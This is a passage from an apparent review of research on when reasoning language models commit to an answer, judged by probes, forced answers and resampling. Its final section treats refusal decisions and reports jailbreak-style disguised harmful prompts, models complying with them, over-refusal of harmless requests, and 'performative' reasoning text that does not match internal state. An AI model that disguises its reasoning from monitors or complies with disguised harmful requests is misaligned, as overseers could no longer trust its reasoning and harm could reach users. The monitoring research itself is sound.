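The timing of the changes also varied by task. In HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA, most came in the middle of the response, while the last-letters task had many near the start. AQuA, MMLU and the last-letters task also had many near the end, where the model may just have been writing its final answer.

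The change-point results rely on a single distance, which, like entropy, can miss a change in the leading answer. If three answers start out equally likely, certainty about the first is 0.82 away from the start, and so is certainty about the second, so y_t is the same before and after a switch between them. The change-point model also compares broken lines with a single straight line, and a smooth S-shaped rise may need several segments. A detected break therefore shows that one line fits badly, but not that the change took only a few tokens.

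The paper also describes weighting each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already makes probable continuations more frequent, so the weighting counts their probability twice. If a few continuations dominate the total, the curve will be noisier than expected from 30 samples.

Bigelow and colleagues addressed several of these problems in their 2026 follow-up. They looked for change points directly in the counts of every answer and used cross-validation to set how large a change must be to count as a break. When they collected 1,000 continuations per sampled token for two questions, most of the jaggedness disappeared, leaving long stretches that were flat or drifted slowly, separated by a few sharp changes.

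Sampling noise makes a curve jagged when each point is estimated from few samples. If the true probability stays at 0.5 and each estimate uses 20 samples, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard deviation of 0.16. Among 100 such differences, the largest will typically be around 0.4, so a jump of that size is expected even when the true probability doesn't change. With 1,000 samples per estimate, the largest difference will typically be around 0.06.

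This method's smoothing assumes segments of slow change with sharp breaks between them, so the smoothed curves are not independent evidence that a decision was abrupt. The raw high-sample curves are better evidence, but they cover only multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. The method's 90% intervals are also too narrow, containing the observed values only 48 to 64% of the time on the questions used for development.

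An approach that takes less compute looks for positions where several next tokens have similar probabilities. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) shows that this can fail because the probability may be split between "company" and "company's" when the choice doesn't affect the answer. The paper instead substitutes alternative tokens, samples several continuations, and checks whether the outcome changes.

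### Measuring how abrupt a change is

*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) places a model's commitment at the token where one answer's share jumps towards 1 and stays there. In its example of a toxic joke, the chance of a toxic result goes from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.7 and then to 1. A researcher using such a definition needs to specify how large the jump has to be.

One measure is the largest jump as a share of the total change. In the joke example it is 60%. A steady ramp over 100 readings gives 1%, and a single step gives 100%. If the curve goes up and down a lot, the net change may be close to zero, so it is better to use squared changes:

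share = largest d_i² / (d_1² + d_2² + … + d_n²)

Here d_i is the change in log-odds from one reading to the next. Even if the changes are independent, normally distributed noise, the share is typically about 7% with 100 readings and more than 20% with 20 readings. A share of 20% is therefore unremarkable in a short trace read once per sentence.

Scalena and colleagues reported that the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. That is well above the ratio of around 1.3 expected from 20 normally distributed changes. But real readings often move sharply at punctuation or at the start of a sentence, so normal noise is a lenient standard. A stricter test is to compare the jumps with those of a probe for an unrelated property on the same traces. Researchers should also check that the new level lasts, for example by comparing the 20 tokens before the jump with the 20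 after it, so that they don't count a brief spike as a decision.

Another approach is to measure how long the rise takes. An S-shaped curve can represent both a step and a broad ramp:

L_t = a + (b − a) × sigmoid((t − c)/w)

The probe score L_t is modeled as a logistic curve that goes from a to b, with its midpoint at token c and its width set by w. The change from 10% to 90% of the rise takes 4.4w tokens, which is about 9 tokens when w is 2 and 880 when w is 200. An estimate of w with an error range is more useful than the label "gradual" or "abrupt" because it can show when the data aren't good enough to tell a step from a ramp. Widely spaced or pooled readings will inflate the estimate of w.

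The dopamine study used a related test, which compares when the signal crosses a low threshold and when it crosses a high one. A step crosses both at almost the same moment, while a ramp crosses the low one much earlier.

Researchers can also line up traces at their individual change points before averaging them, as Latimer and colleagues did. This recovers the jump in the opening example, but it also creates a jump where none exists. Suppose the traces are random walks of 100 steps, with normally distributed changes of standard deviation 1. If each walk is lined up at its largest upward change, the average jumps by about 2.5 at that point and is nearly flat on both sides, although the walks have no moment of decision.

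The spread between the aligned traces distinguishes single steps from random walks. If each trace makes one step between two stable levels, the spread stays constant on either side of the aligned point. If the traces are random walks, it grows with distance from that point. With resampling, half of the continuations can also be used to locate the change point and the other half to measure the jump. This removes jumps caused by sampling noise, but a random walk would still show a jump because its largest change is real.

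The most complete test fits a step model and a ramp model to some traces and compares how well they predict others. Since nobody knows in advance when a new trace will change, the step model has to average over all the possible positions c:

P(trace | step model) = sum over c of P(c) × P(trace | step at c)

The training traces determine P(c), the typical levels before and after the change, and the size of the noise. The ramp model needs to be as flexible as the step model, with a start and slope that can vary and a level section at each end. Both models should allow for correlated noise in neighbouring readings, or a slow fluctuation may look like a series of steps. Adding a model with no change and one with an adjustable transition width guards against choosing between two models that both fit badly.

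Such comparisons need a lot of data. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain*, a neuroscience preprint, simulated neurons with known dynamics. With idealised noise, the comparison identified the correct model 68% of the time from 40 trials and needed about 160 trials to reach 80%. With more realistic noise, it needed about 320. As the random part of the ramps grew, the comparison still classified true steps correctly but increasingly misclassified ramps as steps. These numbers are for spike data, but a researcher can run the same simulation with the noise and trace lengths of a probe study before trusting the study's result.

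### How early a last switch can come by chance

Many studies date the decision to the last time the forced answer changed. An early last switch looks like an early decision, but it often happens by chance. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its score for one over the other follows a random walk with no drift, starting at zero. The forced answer changes whenever the score changes sign. The chance that the last change comes within the first fraction x of the trace is given by the arcsine law, a standard result in probability theory:

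P(last switch before x) = (2/π) × arcsin(√x)

| Part of trace | Walks with no later switch |
|---|---|
| First 1% | 6% |
| First 10% | 20% |
| First 50% | 50% |
| First 90% | 80% |

About 20% of these walks change sign for the last time in the first tenth of their length, and another 20% do so in the last tenth. A score that drifts at random can therefore produce a histogram of commitment points with one peak near the start and another near the end, so those peaks alone don't show that the model decides early in some traces and late in others.

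If a random walk starts with one answer ahead, many traces will never switch. When the initial lead is 0.8 times the standard deviation of the walk's total movement, about 58% of walks never change sign. That is close to the 58.6% of multiple-choice questions on which Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed. A random walk could therefore produce a figure like theirs, though the match doesn't show that the model's score was one.

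Random errors in single readings have a different effect from a wandering score. If each forced answer were an independent coin flip, the last switch would nearly always come in the last few readings. A null model therefore has to match how the readings move. One such model keeps each trace's first score and the size of every later change, but gives each change a random sign. Repeating this many times shows how often the last switch would come early if scores had no tendency to settle. If neighbouring changes tend to go in the same direction, each random sign flip should apply to a whole block of consecutive changes.

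The number of traces also matters. With 100 traces, the arcsine law predicts that about 20, give or take 4, will have their last switch in the first tenth, so 25 would be unremarkable and 40 would be hard to explain by chance.

Resampling gives a more direct test. A researcher can restart the model many times from just after its last switch and count how many continuations end with the new answer. If nearly all do, the outcome was close to fixed by then. If only about half do, the switch was the last one by chance. A driftless random walk would give this second result, because just after crossing zero it has about an even chance of ending on either side, however long it stayed on one side in the original run.

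## When the answer to a question becomes readable

A probe can often read a reasoning model's final answer near the start of the trace when the question mainly tests recall, but usually only later when the question needs several steps of working. Boppana and colleagues measured this difference in two large models and presented the results at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. Whether that description is fair depends on what the rest of the trace does.

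### Recall questions and graduate-level science

The two models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. The comparison was split evenly between MMLU-Redux, a checked version of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each partial trace, the researchers predicted the model's own final choice in three ways, using an attention probe, a forced answer, and a text monitor (the language model Gemini-2.5-Flash).

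On 528 MMLU-Redux questions kept out of training, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe that read one token at a time got 31.9%, little better than the random-label probe's 28.2%. Boppana and colleagues take this to mean that the information is found at particular tokens, so a probe has to search the whole trace for it.

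On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were well above chance from the first step, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved at similar rates. The early readings on these hard questions still contained some information about the final choice. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, the probe, the forced answer, or both matched the final choice on about 60% of questions, compared with 44% expected from two independent random guesses.

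To quantify the difference, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They also calculated the rate with forced answers in place of the probe:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
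| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position runs from 0 to 1 and the monitor's gap behind the probe narrows throughout, the rate is the amount by which the gap shrinks. A rate of 0.417 then means that the gap shrank by about 42 percentage points.

The rate does not measure how far ahead the probe is. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.4 to 0.9 while the monitor's rose from 0.2 to 0.7, the monitor would be 20 points behind throughout, and the rate would be zero. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux.

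Early accuracy may be lower on GPQA-Diamond because the probes weren't trained on such questions. The researchers trained them on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged, and average accuracy fell to 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. But forced answers need no training, and they show the same contrast for DeepSeek-R1, so poor transfer can't fully explain the lower early accuracy.

The comparison with the monitor is a bigger problem. Gemini could probably answer most MMLU-Redux questions itself, and since DeepSeek-R1 usually gets them right, Gemini could predict most of DeepSeek-R1's final answers from the question alone. The instructions described earlier forbid this. The gap therefore shows that the trace does not yet state the answer, but not that the hidden states contain something an outside reader couldn't work out.

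Questions that the model gets wrong are a better test, because there the model's answer differs from the correct one. Han and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B with an attention probe that covered the whole trace so far. On 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. These averages cover positions throughout the reasoning, so they don't show what the probe predicted at the start. Before the text had mentioned any option letter, though, the probe was already 40 points better across all questions than always guessing the most common letter.

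The same researchers did not find early answers in a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through its MMLU-Redux traces, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, while always guessing the most common letter would have been right 26.7% of the time. The probe's accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. But the probe read only the latest 64 tokens, so it may have missed an answer stored further back.

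### Larger and smaller models

Boppana and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-R1 with four distilled models on MMLU-Redux. The best probe's accuracy, averaged over the trace, rose with model size, from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion, 73.4% at 32 billion and 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest model, accuracy began near chance and climbed steeply only in the second half of the trace. Their explanation is that larger models have memorised more, so the same question is easier for them and needs less working.

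That is plausible, but the models differ in more than size. The distilled models are Qwen2.5 models with further training, while DeepSeek-R1 has a different base model. The probes were also less reliable on some models. On the 14-billion-parameter model, probes on most layers couldn't read the answer at all, and the researchers suspect unstable training. Some of the apparent difference between models could therefore come from the probes.

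### A flat curve and a sharp switch

Two DeepSeek-R1 traces from MMLU-Redux show what the averages leave out. The first is for a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B is above 90% from the first step, and it stays there while the model writes that it needs to recall the term and then goes through all four options three times.

In the second example, the question is what Python 3 prints for `print tuple[0]`, given a tuple whose first item is 'abcd'. Python 2 prints the first item, but Python 3 requires brackets after `print`. The probe favours B at first, which matches Python 2's behaviour, and its reading for B rises to 90% after the model has considered each option. At step 38, the model considers the differences between the two versions. The written answer and the probe then both switch, and the probe moves sharply to C.

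Boppana and colleagues present the first trace as performative and the second as genuine. But just before step 38 of the second trace, the probe was also confident while the model was still going over the options. Someone who saw only the first 37 steps could reasonably have called that trace performative too. Because the difference is visible only afterwards, the label is a poor guide to whether the remaining text matters.

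### Does "wait" mark a change of mind?

The researchers next looked at wording that signals a change of course, such as "wait" or "I just realized". They used Gemini to label each step as a backtrack, a realization, a reconsideration or none of these. They then separated the traces in which the probe stayed at 90% or more for the final answer throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, this group contained 215 of 522 traces.

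Changes of course appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these confident traces and in 4.5% of the steps in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such wording usually reflects real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that it occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's readings.

The abstract overstates the result. Given the overall rate of 3.8%, DeepSeek-R1's figures imply that about 15% of its changes of course came from traces where the probe was confident throughout. A trace outside that group may not contain a large shift either, since the probe's confidence could have started at 85% and risen smoothly. Question difficulty could also explain the pattern, because a harder question could make the probe less confident and the model more likely to write "wait" even if the two aren't connected at any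 particular moment.

A test within traces gave mixed results. The researchers defined a probe shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability between consecutive steps, and looked for reconsiderations in the next ten steps. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one. For GPT-OSS on the same questions, they followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the relationship disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. Changing the window or the threshold also altered the results substantially, so neither a "wait" nor a jump in the curve can be used to locate the other.

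### Stopping when the probe is confident

If the probe knows the answer early, it should be possible to stop there and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues tried this, using the probe's top choice as the answer. Boppana and colleagues give these results in their own summary, where the threshold for DeepSeek-R1 was 95% confidence:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 61.3% |
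| Tokens saved, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, MMLU-Redux | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Share of original accuracy kept, GPQA-Diamond | 100.8% | 98.2% |

With a threshold of 80%, DeepSeek-R1 used 50% fewer tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. The paper's abstract reports token savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux but doesn't state the threshold.

These large savings support the view that much of the text on easy questions is unnecessary for the answer. However, keeping 96.7% of the accuracy means losing about one correct answer in thirty. Part of that loss may come from the probe predicting the model's answer incorrectly, and part from errors that the model would have corrected later. Comparing the probe's prediction with the answer the model gives when forced to stop at the same point would separate the two.

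The method also relies on the probe being well calibrated. The DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy on both sets of questions, but the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. Even a perfectly calibrated reading of 90% is wrong one time in ten. In the Python example, a rule that stopped at 90% would have returned B.

### Arithmetic that needs written steps

More than a year earlier, in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) had looked for early answers in a task where one result depends on another. A typical problem reads "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". After seeing three worked examples, the model copies out the equations, writes B=5, substitutes it into the first equation and writes A=6. The problems came in five levels and required up to three calculations each. The models solved nearly all of them.

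Every problem at a given level has the same layout, so each token position always has the same role. This let Kudo and colleagues train a separate linear probe for each combination of position, layer and variable. They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 that shared no sums with the training set. They counted a value as available at the first position where a probe in any layer was right more than 90% of the time.

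In all nine models tested, which had 3 to 34 billion parameters, the results of the calculations needed for the answer crossed this threshold only after the model had begun writing its working. On the problem above, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B read A with 17.9% accuracy before the working and 100% during it. Across the five levels, each needed result typically became readable within the equation that states it, a few tokens before the model wrote the number.

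The 90% threshold misses some early information. Before the reasoning began, the probe for B, which takes only one addition to compute, was already right 50.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. With a 50% threshold, B would count as available before the reasoning in four of the nine models, all from the Qwen family.

Kudo and colleagues tested whether the model uses its partial information about B by replacing blocks of hidden states with those from a different problem. Replacing the states at "B=2+3" in the prompt hardly ever changed Qwen2.5-7B's value for B, but replacing those at the model's own copy of that equation did. In other model families, replacing the prompt states had a weak effect. The final answer likewise depended mainly on the most recent equations.

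Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written chain faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer. The evidence is good for these problems, but the researchers held the text fixed while they replaced the states, so the experiment couldn't detect an early answer that influences which text the model writes. The worked examples may also encourage late calculation, because they show the model that it will write out every step. When a problem included an equation that didn't affect the answer, the probe never read that equation's result with more than 44% accuracy, so the model doesn't seem to compute everything it could.

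Together with the results on MMLU-Redux, this suggests that the number of dependent steps matters more than how obscure the subject is. A model may recall a historical term in a single pass through its layers, but it cannot work out A until it has B. Kudo and colleagues similarly distinguish tasks that a model can answer from factual or common-sense knowledge. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) studies answers of that kind, which researchers can decode and steer before the reasoning begins.

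### Reading the answer through the output layer

Training a probe can go wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, avoided training one by using the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had to choose its next token from that layer. At the end of each step, they measured the probability of the correct answer's token and treated anything above 0.3 as commitment.

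They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their alignment score is the share of steps where the two signals agree, meaning both indicate an answer or neither does. The average was 61.9% across seven question sets and nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on the graph-planning task ProsQA to 91.6% for the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

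A high score doesn't necessarily mean that the trace is an honest record. If a model never finds the correct answer, the lens reading can stay low and the text can omit the answer, so every step counts as aligned. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.9% for alignment on GPQA-Diamond, although it got none of 40 questions right in one test on that benchmark.

The paper's main claim is that 58.0% of 168,302 mismatch events were "confabulated steps", which Li and colleagues interpret as the model continuing to write after it has settled on an answer. They count a mismatch as a confabulated step if the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. This also includes the opposite case, where the text has already mentioned the correct answer but the lens's probability for it stays near zero. Such cases may be common, because about 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the lens did not reach the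 answer at least two steps before the text.

Li and colleagues report that the committed answer never changed during 1,704 confabulated steps in 314 traces. But they had selected steps where the answer's probability barely changed, which nearly guarantees this result. The answer's average probability of 0.85 is more informative because it shows that the lens favoured the answer in this sample, which is less than 2% of all the confabulated steps.

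Two other checks partly support the readout. A tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four settings. Patchscopes, which has the model interpret a hidden state in a separate prompt, agreed on about 75%. In nearly all the disagreements, the answer was readable with Patchscopes but not with the logit lens, so answers may be present earlier than the logit lens shows. One of the paper's examples also suggests this. Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum of 16 in one step, where the lens gave that answer a probability of 0.00, and stated the result in the next step, where the probability was 1.00.

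To test whether the signal affects the answer, the researchers removed the answer token's direction from the hidden states. In the 32-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 on ProsQA, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 11 of 20 cases (55%). Some outputs turned into repeated fragments of the answer word, so the intervention may have damaged the model's ability to write that word rather than reversed its decision.

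Two further experiments test whether the later text is necessary. In the first, cutting a trace at a confabulated step raised accuracy by 7.8 points compared with cutting at a random step. Some advantage was expected because the researchers picked the confabulated step that had the highest probability for the correct answer. The advantage was only 2.8 points when compared with a nearby step, and it disappeared on GPQA-Diamond and competition mathematics.

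The second experiment is more convincing. Li and colleagues replaced the text of one confabulated step with text from another trace and kept the rest of the trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a different step. Evidently, most single steps can be replaced with little loss of accuracy, and confabulated steps with even less. The exception was the logic task PrOntoQA, where replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

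### Is the rest of the trace a performance?

Boppana and colleagues use "performative" to mean only a mismatch between the text and the model's apparent internal state, not that the model is pretending. They add that a model trained for accuracy may have good reason to continue its chain of thought even when it is confident.

Suppose, for example, that a model's first answer is right 90% of the time, and that checking it corrects half of the mistakes without introducing new ones. The answer then stays the same in 95 of 100 traces, and in each of those the checking looks unnecessary. Yet it has raised accuracy from 90% to 95%. Whether checking is useful therefore depends on what happens across many traces, including the few in which it finds a mistake. In the planted-error experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the model usually recovered from a wrong answer inserted into its reasoning, which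 shows that later text can correct an earlier mistake.

There is better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers after the commitment boundary, gpt-oss-20b nearly always kept its answer. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in only 61% of runs. The comparison is a little unfair because in the second case they also removed all the text after the boundary, so the model had no opportunity to detect the errors.

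In another test, *Drop the Act* trained models while withholding the reward from traces in which a probe detected a lot of text after the model had committed to an answer. Such text fell by 11 to 100%, while accuracy held steady or improved, so models can evidently learn to do without much of it. The original models may still have used it, since retraining may also have changed how they reach the answer.

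Results from corrupting the chain vary by model as well as by task. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and measured the correct answer's lead over its closest rival. On PrOntoQA, this cut the lead by 84% on average for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-2-9B, which got 99% of the problems right, the lead grew by about half. Gemma seems not to have needed the chain at all, so it is reasonable to call the chain "performative" in that case. Information that a probe can read can also go unused. On a bracket-matching task, a probe could read the current nesting depth from Gemma with 82% accuracy, but the model got every problem wrong.

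Researchers also disagree about how much difficulty matters. Scalena and colleagues argue that the amount of text after the commitment boundary depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. But their sample excludes questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found the largest gap on those questions, so the two results are compatible. Model family may matter more than difficulty among questions that require reasoning.

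The average accuracy curves don't show how a single decision unfolds. The gradual rise on GPQA-Diamond could come from answers that each appear abruptly at a different point, which is the averaging error described earlier. Scalena and colleagues found that confidence in gpt-oss-20b's traces on mathematics problems was usually near either its starting level or its final level. A high average at the start of MMLU-Redux traces is also ambiguous. An accuracy of 80% could mean that 80% of the answers are already settled and the rest are open, or that every answer still has a 20% chance of changing. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe stayed above 90% throughout in only 41% of the traces.

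## When a model settles on refusing or complying

Deciding whether to refuse often takes less reasoning than answering a science question, because there are only two main outcomes and the prompt usually contains everything the model needs to choose between them. A model could still use its trace to work out what an ambiguous request is for, but probes and resampling both suggest that on most prompts the outcome is nearly fixed when the trace begins or soon after.

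### The outcome at the first thinking token

The most extensive study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, June 2026), covers four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The prompts were 2,500 harmful requests, most disguised to get past a model's safeguards, and 2,885 harmless requests that look dangerous. Four safety classifiers voted on whether each final response complied.

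The researchers chose test sets on which these models often make mistakes. Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B complied with only 26.5%, but it also refused 44.9% of the harmless ones.

Their probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the first token of the trace, reduced to its 100 main directions of variation. It predicted refusal or compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model, and a balanced accuracy of about 88%. They set the threshold for each fifth of the data using the other four fifths, so it wasn't tuned on the cases used to test it.

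The signal rises sharply at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Chat models that don't reason before answering seem to form refusals in the same place. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues removed the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, and the models became much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A model can recognise a dangerous request before it settles on refusing. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave unsafe medical requests to Gemma-3-27B and used a second model to describe its hidden states in words. Concern appeared in the descriptions while Gemma was still reading the request. But in the 14 cases that ended in refusal, an explicit intention to refuse appeared in only 5 during reading and in all 14 once Gemma was writing. The sample is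 small, and the second model may add content that isn't in the hidden states, but the result raises the question of whether an early refusal probe detects recognition of danger or an intention to refuse.

### The decision or the kind of prompt

Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a control given only the first generated word. That is a weak text baseline because the first word often doesn't indicate the outcome. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 begin the vast majority of their responses to harmful requests with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. The hidden state at that point also reflects the whole prompt, so a probe could beat the control by recognising the kind of prompt.

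The pooled result rules out the simplest version of this worry, which is that the probe only distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. These models often comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Given the refusal rates that Ri and colleagues report, a classifier that used only whether a request was harmful would predict the outcome with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65, depending on the model.

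The researchers also scored harmful and harmless prompts separately. Within either group, knowing whether a request is harmful doesn't help predict refusal, so separate scores remove this shortcut, but not finer ones such as recognising which test set a prompt came from. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one test set, 43% from another and 3% from a third, so recognising the test set would by itself give an AUROC of about 0.67 on the harmless prompts. A probe that recognised topics or styles of disguise could do better.

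A text baseline trained on the full prompt would show how close a predictor could get to the probe's 0.84 to 0.95 from the request alone. A match would not rule out that the probe tracks the model's decision, because the model might be using the same features of the prompt to decide. To show that a probe tracks the decision, researchers would need to compare traces that start from the same prompt but end differently.

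### Separation falls in the middle of the trace

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the hidden states of the two groups are at each position. They used a version of the Fisher discriminant, which in simplified form is:

J(t) = |m_R(t) − m_C(t)|² / V(t)

Here m_R(t) is the average hidden state at position t in traces that end in refusal, and m_C(t) is the average in traces that end in compliance. V(t) is the variance within the two groups, summed over all the numbers in the hidden state. The researchers first rescaled each number to have the same overall variance, so that a few large ones wouldn't dominate. J is high when the two averages are far apart relative to the variance within each group.

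Separation follows a U-shaped curve that starts high, stays low through the middle of the trace, and rises again at the end. The researchers found the same shape in all five other models they tried, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. More varied text in the middle of a trace can raise V(t) by itself, so the dip doesn't necessarily mean that the models become undecided.

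Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different curve in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, where they averaged a refusal probe's readings over harmful prompts. In models with poor safety training, the average rose, levelled off at a high value, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens of the trace, where the template closes the reasoning. They interpret this "refusal cliff" as the model intending to refuse throughout its reasoning and then switching to compliance. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

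The probe's training data make that interpretation doubtful. All the examples of refusal were responses to harmful requests, and all the examples of compliance were ordinary conversations, so the probe could have reached its validation accuracy of over 95% by detecting harmful content. If it did, its readings will stay high through the middle of any trace about a harmful request, whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

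This would also make the two curves compatible, because Yin and colleagues plot the level of a signal, while J measures the distance between groups. If the level is high in both refusing and complying traces in the middle, the average is high but the groups are close together. At the end, the level falls in traces that are about to comply, which lowers the average and separates the groups again.

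Yang and colleagues found a drop at the opposite end of the trace. They measured how strongly hidden states point in a refusal direction in three distilled reasoning models and in ordinary chat models from the same families. On harmful requests, the gap between the two kinds widened abruptly at the first generated token. It widened far more for the Llama pair than for the smaller Qwen pair.

The lower level at that token, which they call a collapse of refusal, is to be expected even in a reasoning model that later refuses. A chat model that is going to refuse is already writing its refusal there, while a reasoning model is starting its trace. A probe could still predict the outcome well at the same token, as long as the traces that will end in refusal remain distinguishable from the others.

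### Changes of stance in the text

Ri and colleagues used resampling to find out when the outcome is fixed, generating eight traces per prompt and running eight continuations from points along each trace. After the first 20% of the trace, the variance in outcome between continuations was under 0.2.

That threshold isn't very strict. On the usual 0-or-1 scale, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If two of eight continuations go the other way, the variance is 0.19, so a trace can meet the threshold and still have a one-in-four chance of ending differently.

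A second experiment used a stricter standard. Three language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards compliance, towards refusal, or neutral, and the researchers took the majority label. Wherever the stance changed, they ran 100 continuations from before the change and 100 from after it. They called the outcome "locked" if at least 95% of the continuations from before the change already ended the same way.

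Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained any change of stance. About three quarters of the changes came after the outcome was locked, and 71 to 92% of them had no statistically significant effect on it.

| Model | Changes of stance per trace | Changes per trace that moved the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 |
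| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Ri and colleagues call the changes without a significant effect "performative". Some of them may have had a small effect. If the continuations were evenly split between refusal and compliance before the change, comparing 100 from before it with 100 from after it can reliably detect only a shift of more than about 14 percentage points. In other cases there was little room for an effect. If 99 of 100 continuations already end in refusal, a sentence that leans towards refusal can't raise that number much.

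The changes that did move the outcome are unlikely to be statistical flukes, because 87% to 98% of them moved it toward the new stance, whereas flukes would move it in either direction. The models can therefore deliberate about a request in a way that affects the response, but they seldom do.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It scored the harmfulness of reasoning traces and final answers, and found that reasoning models rarely explore unsafe ideas in their traces. When a trace did become harmful, the final answer usually became more harmful too.

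Thinking can still affect the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut traces short at various points and made the models respond. Three of the four models complied more often the longer they had been allowed to think, with harmful and harmless requests alike, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse. A probe trained on final outcomes can learn a regular effect like this and account for it at the first token. Outcomes can therefore be predictable early even if thinking changes many of them, as long as it changes them in a predictable way.

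### Forecasting unsafe responses from partial traces

An earlier study, *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), used only harmful prompts, so the distinction between harmful and harmless ones doesn't arise. It tested five models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, a kind of training that often weakens a model's earlier tendency to refuse. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and had the model respond from there, so each label describes a response the model gave at that point. A linear probe read the last layer at the end of each sentence.

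They compared the probe with several ways of reading the text. One was GPT-4.1-nano, which saw the request and the trace. Another was ModernBERT, a small language model that they trained for the task, and a third was a set of classifiers built to detect harmful text. Their main measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals that the method found. They also reported PR-AUC, which summarises the same two shares over all possible thresholds. These are the results for traces of 500 tokens on the StrongReject test set, on a scale of 100:

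| Model | F1: probe | F1: best text method | PR-AUC: probe | PR-AUC: best text method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

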